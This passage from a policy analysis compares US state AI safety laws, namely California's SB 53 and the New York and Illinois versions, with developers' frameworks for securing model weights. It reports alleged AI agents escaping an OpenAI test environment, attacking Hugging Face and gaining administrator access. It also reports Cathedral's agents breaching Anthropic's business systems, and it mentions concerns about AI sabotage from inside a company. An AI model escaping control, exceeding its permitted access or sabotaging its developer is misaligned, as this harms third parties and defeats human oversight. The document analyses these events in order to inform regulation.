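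The developer must also describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but this does not require it to adopt any of them. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it follows a general cybersecurity standard and has decided not to use RAND's levels.

### Two firms under the same law

Suppose that two invented companies, Marlow and Pennant, have equally capable frontier models and revenue of $2 billion each. In its framework, Marlow promises to protect against crime syndicates and insiders, to limit access to the unencrypted weights to 40 employees, to review their permissions every three months, and to hire outside testers to attack its systems twice a year. Marlow does nearly all of this, but one review takes place five weeks late, and 43 people have access in the meantime.

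Pennant's framework describes password-protected servers, access for staff with a business need, and a yearly review. About 600 employees have such a need, and the review takes place on time.

Marlow has violated its framework in two ways, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Marlow announced that it had met all its commitments that year, the announcement might be a third violation, unless Marlow made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Pennant has broken none of its commitments, even though a criminal could try to bribe any of 600 employees there, compared with only 43 at Marlow.

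Other parts of SB 53 reduce the difference, mostly by helping Marlow. Because the penalty depends on severity, a late review and three extra people would probably bring a penalty far below the maximum, and the Attorney General might not bother to sue. Marlow could also raise its limit to 50 people and publish a justification, which would make another breach less likely but would not excuse the earlier one. Weakening the promise is therefore Marlow's safest legal course, even if its engineers could keep the original one.

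If Pennant advertised its security as among the best in the industry, the Attorney General could call that a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Pennant must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. If those showed that the model could give expert help with a biological weapon, customers and legislators might ask why the model was so poorly protected. That could embarrass Pennant into improving its security, but SB 53 would not require it to.

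The redaction rule could spare Pennant some of this embarrassment. Disclosing that 600 employees can access the weights would help an attacker choose a target, so Pennant has a plausible cybersecurity reason to redact the number. Firms with weaker protection may have a stronger argument for redacting the details.

Pennant's main risk lies outside the framework rules. SB 53 preserves every duty developers have under other laws, including negligence law. If thieves stole Pennant's model and people were harmed, honest compliance with a weak framework would not be a complete defence, and Pennant's own account of its security could be evidence against it. Pennant therefore faces a greater risk than Marlow of a lawsuit after a disaster, though a smaller risk of a penalty under SB 53.

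### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A similar problem came up within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, though it concerned safeguards other than weight security. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework required extra safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

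OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, although it admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxy measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

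The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Even without a ruling, the dispute shows how loose wording helps a developer. A promise with a number in it, such as Marlow's 40 employees, leaves much less room for dispute. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

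### The stricter bill of 2024

The California legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, a standard that does not depend on what a firm has promised.

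A duty of reasonable care would reverse the positions of Marlow and Pennant. Marlow's three extra employees would hardly matter, but Pennant would have to explain to a court why 600 people needed access when its competitor managed with about 40.

The disadvantage is that nobody could have told Pennant in advance whether the right number was 40 or 200, and the answer might have come only after a theft and years of litigation. Courts would also have looked partly at what other developers did, so firms as a group would have kept some influence over the standard, but a single firm could not have lowered its own duty by promising less.

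SB 53 mentions care only in its opening findings. The legislature says there that it intends to create more transparency, but that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The contrast suggests that lawmakers thought the public needs due care but that SB 53 does not itself require it. A court could use the finding to interpret an unclear provision, especially since SB 53 calls for liberal construction, but would struggle to derive a separate duty from it.

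### How detailed a framework should be

The amount of detail in a framework largely determines whether anyone can enforce it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail as one of the main choices California faces in implementing SB 53. It argues that early decisions on such matters will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

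As the title indicates, the state trusts companies to choose suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies gain the means to verify their claims. Ziosi and her co-authors see this as a way to avoid the risk of locking in ineffective policies by regulating too early or leaving the public vulnerable by regulating too late. A disclosure law produces evidence on which lawmakers can base stricter rules later.

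This is a good argument for SB 53 as a first step, and the report says SB 53 should not be the last. The report calls for stronger outside evaluation and for the government to receive more information on serious incidents. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

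SB 53's provisions for verifying weight security are weak. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but the law gives it no power to inspect a data centre or review access records. The state would probably learn of poor security from a whistleblower, or after someone had been hurt.

More detailed frameworks would help. An official or a journalist can do little with "we restrict access to authorised staff" but could investigate a claim that no more than 40 people have access. However, attackers can also use the detail, and under SB 53 a developer that gives more detail makes more promises it could break. Developers could compromise by publishing the security goal and the main commitments, and redacting exact configurations but keeping them on file.

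SB 53 does not authorise any agency to write rules on how detailed a developer's framework must be. The Attorney General could try to set a minimum by suing a developer over a vague framework, on the ground that it does not "describe" the firm's practices as the law requires. Otherwise the legislature would have to set one.

### The New York and Illinois versions

Governor Gavin Newsom called California's SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In New York, an amending bill, S.8828, has brought the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to California's law. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that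 only Illinois requires an outside audit.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Weight security | The developer publishes its practices and follows them | A published framework on the Californian model | The same wording as California's |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
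| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Illinois copied California's item on weights word for word, along with the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. During 2027, a large developer will have to file a statement with Illinois identifying the company, its offices and, if privately held, its main owners, but it will not yet need a framework there. The delay makes little practical difference because the same companies already publish frameworks for California.

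Another law firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard". This is true of the paperwork, since one document can largely satisfy all three laws. But some developers may still protect their weights better than others. Marlow and Pennant, for example, have very different frameworks, and each could send its own to all three states.

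Having several laws also increases the penalties a developer could face for breaking a promise. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the General Assembly's engrossed version, penalized a developer that failed to comply with its own framework, as SB 53 does. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the penalty amounts in the final law. From 2028, Marlow's late review could lead to penalties in both California and Illinois, while Pennant would face none in either state.

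Illinois gives federal standards a larger role than California does. In Illinois, a developer that meets a designated federal standard complies with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets that standard. In California, it complies only with the incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must include equivalent incident reporting and outside audits, and must aim to address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois Act. None of these conditions mentions weights. Illinois officials could refuse to designate a federal law that ignored weight security because it was not substantially equivalent, but a developer could argue that equivalence on overall risk was enough.

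### What the Illinois audit tests

Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result.

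The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", the part of the Act that obliges a developer to publish a framework and follow it. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. Since that part of the Act sets no level of security, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

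The auditor must also provide a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. This phrase most naturally covers how the company makes sure it keeps its commitments, such as who signs off on access and who notices when a review is late, because the Act ties the controls to implementation and mentions the senior staff responsible for it. The requirement is still the strongest argument for a broader audit. An auditor reading the phrase broadly might comment on whether the protections around the weights would stop a capable attacker.

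Pennant would pass such an audit easily. The auditor would confirm that the servers had passwords, that the 600 employees had a business need and that the yearly review had taken place. At Marlow, the auditor would have to decide whether a late review and three extra people amounted to a material deviation. If not, Marlow could still receive a clean report, so small slips matter less in the audit than under the penalty rule.

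The audit is still useful. Under SB 53, the public has little way of knowing whether Marlow limits access to 40 people. An outside auditor who can read the unredacted framework and inspect the records makes a false promise much riskier. Auditors who visit several developers may also notice that one is far behind the others, although the Act does not require them to report this and confidentiality rules may prevent it.

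The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. The officials who decide whether to sue may therefore learn less about the developer's security than the auditor it pays.

### California's suit against OpenAI

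California's first large case against an AI developer over security relies on much older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported the public nuisance claim. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public authorities to end a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53.

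The case concerns an escape by AI agents rather than a theft by outsiders. The complaint alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. It alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

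Some of the allegations also bear on weight security. In a separate incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The opening of the complaint does not allege that anyone copied weights, but an intruder with such access might be well placed to try. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

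SB 53 may have been a poor fit for these facts. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the complaint's opening describes break-ins and compromised databases. The Attorney General could still have looked for evidence that OpenAI broke a promise in its published framework, or that a model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

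The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public with assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring. These opening allegations refer to internal policies and public statements in general, and do not name SB 53 or the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety framework. SB 53 penalises departures only from the framework, while the law on unfair business practices can also cover a blog post or a promise to customers. If the case later depends on the framework, section 17200 offers a way to bring it in, since a practice that breaks another law can count as unlawful under that section.

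The nuisance claim goes further because it does not depend on a broken promise. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A court that accepted this reasoning could hold a firm like Pennant liable for endangering others even if it had fully followed its own modest framework.

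The complaint also suggests that a developer's security is hard to verify from outside. In response to subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has ruled on any of the complaint's allegations. The Attorney General is asking for an injunction as well as penalties. If the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to adopt particular safeguards, and California would then have a prescribed standard for that one company.

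## What developers have promised in their own frameworks

The state laws and the EU Code leave the main choices about weight security to each developer's own framework. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with a published framework.

Three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answer the same questions about weight security quite differently. The range across the industry is wider still, since the International AI Safety Report found that some developers had made no public security commitment.

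The document with legal force may be different from a developer's best-known one. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. An Attorney General who accused either company of breaking its framework would probably have to start from the compliance document, although a false claim in the better-known one could still count as a misleading statement.

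Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) completes the comparison.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026; security goals updated 19 October 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026; Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Attackers it aims to stop | "Most attackers" | Insiders; no outside attacker named | Insiders and well-resourced non-state actors, for misuse risks |
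| Security level or controls | Keeps its existing "ASL-3" protections; recommends RAND's SL4 to the industry for stronger models | A list of controls, no level | "Security Level 2+", built on RAND's SL2 |
| What triggers stronger protection | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" |
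| Who checks | A roughly yearly outside review of procedure; outside review of risk reports in some cases | Internal and outside testers; auditors and certifiers | A corporate governance body |
| Main gap | Which attackers the current protections cover | Outside attackers, figures and test results | Outside accountability |

### OpenAI's list of controls

The four rows of the security table in the Frontier Governance Framework cover unreleased weights, the interfaces that reach them, insider threats and security assurance. Their headings closely match four of the five parts of the EU Code's Appendix 4. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, logs access to them, and requires multifactor login and approval from more than one person. It screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in closed environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.

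OpenAI's version omits the Code's few numbers. The Code calls for at least 256-bit encryption and a check of access permissions every six months, while OpenAI promises encryption and "regular review". OpenAI also writes that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged", which means it may not be. The fuller version for the AI Office may contain exact figures, but a customer or a foreign court has only the summary.

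A more serious gap is that OpenAI does not name the outside attackers it expects. It says its controls meet "the goals described above", which are to prevent unauthorised access and to keep its assets confidential, intact and available. Almost any company could claim the same goals. After a theft, nobody could tell from this text whether OpenAI had meant its defences to stop a lone hacker or a foreign intelligence service. As a signatory to the EU Code, OpenAI must name its expected attackers somewhere, so it may have done so in a document that only the AI Office can read.

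The framework also sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers but does not tie any of its security controls to a tier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does tie security controls to levels of ability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, "High" ability in any of three areas triggers security controls. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. Company leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

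The same commentary pointed out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, made Astra the first model placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anyone who stole Astra's weights would have a powerful tool for breaking into other organisations.

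Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore revising the rules for its most dangerous category when a model first entered that category. The posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* page do not include a new version of the framework.

### Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+

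Of the three, only Google DeepMind bases its current commitment on a level of RAND's scale. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, the company raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". That level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Google DeepMind therefore aims to defend against roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but without adopting the SL3 label. It may have avoided the label because SL3 also includes a long list of measures, and because a developer can take some steps against a group of attackers without being confident of stopping them. A court that read "2+" as one step below another firm's "3" could easily overestimate or underestimate the difference between the two.

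Google DeepMind's framework ties its strongest protections to critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer takes further precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies security measures before a model reaches these levels. In April 2026, the company added "tracked" levels in some areas.

The checking is mostly internal. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* explains that before general release, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The analysis of version 3.1 welcomed the higher security standard but criticised the new governance section as thin and the framework for relying on internal judgement.

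### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

Anthropic's policy sets out two standards: the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), apply to models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, it hopes they will leave its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

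Anthropic's recommendation to the industry and its own plan differ at the next threshold, which covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which means withstanding routine operations by leading state agencies. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats.

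Anthropic's written recommendation describes what it thinks adequate security would probably require, but the company has promised to do less. Someone suing Anthropic after a theft could quote the recommendation as an expert opinion on reasonable care. Anthropic would reply that the recommendation describes what developers should do together, and that it openly declined to commit to it alone.

The recommended level of security also depends on international politics. Anthropic wants developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible international safety regime. At the threshold for automated research, it adds that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If a major power joined, other members could stop counting its intelligence services as potential attackers, and the same model might need less security.

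Outside checks on Anthropic's weight security are limited. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but the review does not assess the results. Anthropic also regularly publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models' dangers. It must submit a Risk Report to an outside reviewer if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases.

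Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to have experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but not in computer security. Anthropic can divide the work among specialists, so a security expert might take part. However, a reviewer who knew a lot about biological weapons and little about protecting servers would still meet the stated criteria.

### How far the three agree

Suppose a crime syndicate offers an engineer $500,000 to steal a model's weights, which she can access through her job. Google DeepMind's standard for misuse risks includes insiders, so it is meant to stop someone like her. OpenAI lists measures that should make the theft harder, including a second person's approval and monitoring for unusual behaviour, but sets no goal of stopping any particular kind of insider. Whether Anthropic aims to stop her depends on whether an exclusion from 2025 still applies, because the current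 policy neither repeats nor withdraws it.

All three developers mention insider threats, and at each one the company's leadership decides whether protection is sufficient. None of the commitments described above clearly covers a targeted operation by a capable state. OpenAI does not name outside attackers, Google DeepMind's security level for misuse extends only to non-state actors, and Anthropic recommends SL4 but does not promise it.

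Ranking developers by their actual security would be guesswork, because OpenAI calls its list of controls non-exhaustive and Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. Either company could have stronger protections than it has published. The published texts show what each developer has promised and that developers share an interest in certain controls, but not that they have the same level of protection.

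### The exclusion of insiders in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its security promise on 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy. The ASL-3 Security Standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

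Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 standard for the first time. The company had removed a difficult group of attackers from the standard's scope just before it had to meet the standard.

Anthropic reasoned that neither of the dangers behind the standard depended much on insider theft. Its main concern about weapons was that many people might gain access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards in general, was more likely to cause this than theft. It considered the added risk from employees small because few of them would be capable of stealing the weights. Its main concern about automated research was that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require stealing weights.

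This argument is reasonable about probability, since few employees are capable of such a theft, but it understates the harm if one succeeds. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model whose safeguards they could remove. The developer could not recall the published file, whereas it can repair its own service after a jailbreak.

The timing has two plausible explanations. Anthropic may have found that it could not meet the original standard in time and lowered it. Or its staff may have looked closely at the standard only when it was about to apply to a real model, and concluded that the footnote required more than the risk justified. The public record fits both explanations. Outsiders can see that the change happened because Anthropic logged it and gave reasons.

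The EU Code partly reversed the effect two months later. Anthropic signed the Code, so the security goal it sets under the Code must address insiders, including infiltrators, even if its voluntary standard excludes some of them.

Anthropic's later versions say more about insiders but leave unclear whether the ASL-3 protections must stop them. Version 3.4 mentions the exclusion only in its changelog, and promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections without listing the attackers they should stop. For models that can automate research, it recommends that developers make sure even a malicious employee with the highest level of access cannot use a model to help cause a catastrophe. This would require restrictions on everyone, including the chief executive.

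Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The target date is 1 January 2027. In July 2026 the company also stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the fully unredacted Risk Report, though at least 200 employees must still receive it. Anthropic said some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter internal controls as the company grew.

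### Promises that became goals

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite changed its policy more than the footnote had. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of version 3.0, describes the original approach as a set of "if-then" commitments, in which a dangerous ability automatically required stronger safeguards. The new policy relies on public goals and regular risk reports, although Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

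Anthropic had already replaced its detailed requirements for ASL-3 with more general ones about outcomes in October 2024. At the same time, it published a non-binding list of 17 planned security measures. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason, using a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and sweep its offices for surveillance devices.

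By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid", and it now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. The EU Code, by contrast, lost a named security level during drafting but kept its controls. A developer that follows both approaches has to defend its overall argument about risk in one document and account for individual measures in another.

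The security goals in Anthropic's roadmap are easier to track because most have dates. Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments", but it records each change. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows what happened to a project on extreme security:

- In February 2026, Anthropic suggested building a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks and matching physical protection.
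- In April, it set a deadline of 15 May for a list of the necessary components and a first analysis of costs and timing.
- On 5 May, it postponed this to 30 September so that staff could work on general improvements to security. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.
- In October, it reported that it had built a prototype and broadly achieved the goal, although it had put little work into physical security. It had begun to introduce some of the controls and planned to run models in isolated environments soon.

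The deadline slipped and Anthropic dropped part of the original idea, but it made more progress on isolation than its comments in May had suggested. Outsiders can see this only because Anthropic keeps the old versions of its framework online.

Anthropic's largest current security goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. But the company considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The systems that most need protection could therefore exist several months before the improvements are due. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but this one may not be among them.

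### What happens when a rival does less

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a competitor clause in the strict sense, meaning that it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

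The clause refers to safeguards in general, so it is unclear whether it covers weight security. Security controls are among the measures that a High rating triggers, which suggests that it does. But the reasoning behind the clause fits misuse safeguards better. If a rival sells an equally capable model that will help anyone build a weapon, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help.

The same is true of theft only if the rival's weights are also available. A thief who can only query the rival's model has no copy to modify, run in secret or pass on, and would still gain a great deal by stealing OpenAI's weights. Lower security for OpenAI's weights would be easier to justify if the rival had published its own, which is also when the EU Code's exemption for weaker models can apply.

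Anthropic's policy differs in that the company never promised the higher standard unconditionally, so the policy has no provision for lowering it after a rival's bad behaviour. Anthropic says of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It fears that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

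Anthropic then makes three conditional promises. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development if necessary. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

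These promises cover weight security because the recommendations behind them include protection against theft. However, neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would still be committed to its own plan, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with those of other developers if industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks those developers already create. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

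According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. This explains why one company's efforts may achieve little, but it is not a rule and does not by itself allow Google DeepMind to do less.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR, an independent reviewer, has compared the frameworks and identified elements they share. Its comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite. The shared elements are useful evidence of what developers consider normal, but two frameworks can both mention weight security and still be designed to stop very different attackers.

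METR's example framework for developers offers a more concrete comparison. One of its sample risk tiers covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The imaginary company must meet RAND's SL3 security goal before developing such a model. METR warns that its sample measures may not be sufficient and that the EU Code does not prescribe them.

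From OpenAI's description, Astra appears to be well beyond that tier. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar top tier for cyberattacks but sets no security level for it. OpenAI may well protect Astra at SL3 or above, but the public can't use the framework to hold OpenAI to that level.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more critical. It called for transparent outside audits, or at least for OpenAI to share the results of staged attacks. It also asked OpenAI to be more open about past incidents and to follow the model of Anthropic's policy by naming the attackers it planned to resist and those it did not. The 2026 governance framework meets a small part of this request. It refers to outside assessments, staged attacks and security certifications, but gives no results and still does not name the outside attackers.

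### The Cathedral intrusion

An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a developer's documents with its practice. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents from the start-up Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, sells AI security tools to companies and the government.

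A fuller account appeared in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's review of Cathedral's draft findings. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its agents exploited weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salaries, job offer details and internal messages about advanced AI models.

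Cathedral presented the result as a warning to American companies. It argued that ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that defences had fallen badly behind new attack methods. It said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contact details and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or the model weights. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quoted the company as saying its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had blocked the access the same day. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

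Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bounty rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. It said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This does not necessarily contradict the 12-hour figure, which may count only the time the agents needed to find a way in through the commercial tools.

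Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's invitation and judged the problem significant. He said that everyone struggles with connections between outside applications and company systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its business systems and its weights held, as it should in a well-designed system. The intrusion does not show that the weights were easy to steal, or that they were safe from a stronger attacker. Cathedral was at least nominally working under bounty rules, while a criminal group could have kept quiet and used what it found to go further. Salary records and private messages could help such a group decide which employee to bribe or impersonate.

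The agents used flaws in third-party applications, which Anthropic disabled until the suppliers had confirmed repairs. For models at its first weapons threshold, Anthropic's own standard recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, "such as centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". The company expects to meet that recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. Because the agents did not reach the weights, the incident does not prove that Anthropic fell short of the recommendation, but it does reveal a weakness in a kind of control that the company considers important.

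## Controls written from outside by standards bodies and the US government

Standards bodies in Europe and the United States have begun to write security requirements for AI, but none has yet produced detailed, mandatory controls for model weights. The one finished standard mentions weights in a single provision, and the most detailed text is a voluntary first draft.

The US government can issue binding orders, and it has twice used export law to restrict who may receive advanced models. Its January 2025 rule also set conditions on how companies guarded weights abroad, but the next administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

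### ETSI's baseline

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard from the standards organisation ETSI, with 13 principles for protecting AI systems from design to disposal. It grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code that the government planned to turn into a global standard through ETSI. In a public consultation, 80 per cent of respondents endorsed that plan.

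Under the ETSI standard, if weights could be confidential, the developer "shall put proportionate protections in place". This is the only provision that mentions weights, and ETSI took it unchanged from the British code. The word "shall" marks a requirement, but the standard does not specify what the protections should be proportionate to. One developer might consider the harm a thief could do with the model, while another might consider only its own financial loss.

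The standard also lets the company operating an AI system consider the cost of controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Frontier developers usually operate their own models, so a developer willing to take more risk can justify doing less to protect them.

Other provisions protect weights indirectly and are easier to check:

- The developer must keep an inventory of its AI assets.
- It must develop and tune models in separate environments, where people and programs have only the access they need.
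- If it offers customers a software interface to the model, it must guard against attacks through that interface, for example by limiting the rate of queries so that nobody can easily reverse engineer the model.

Pennant, the hypothetical company where 600 employees can access the weights, could probably comply by adding an inventory, a separate development environment and a query limit. All 600 could keep their access as long as each of them needed it for their work.

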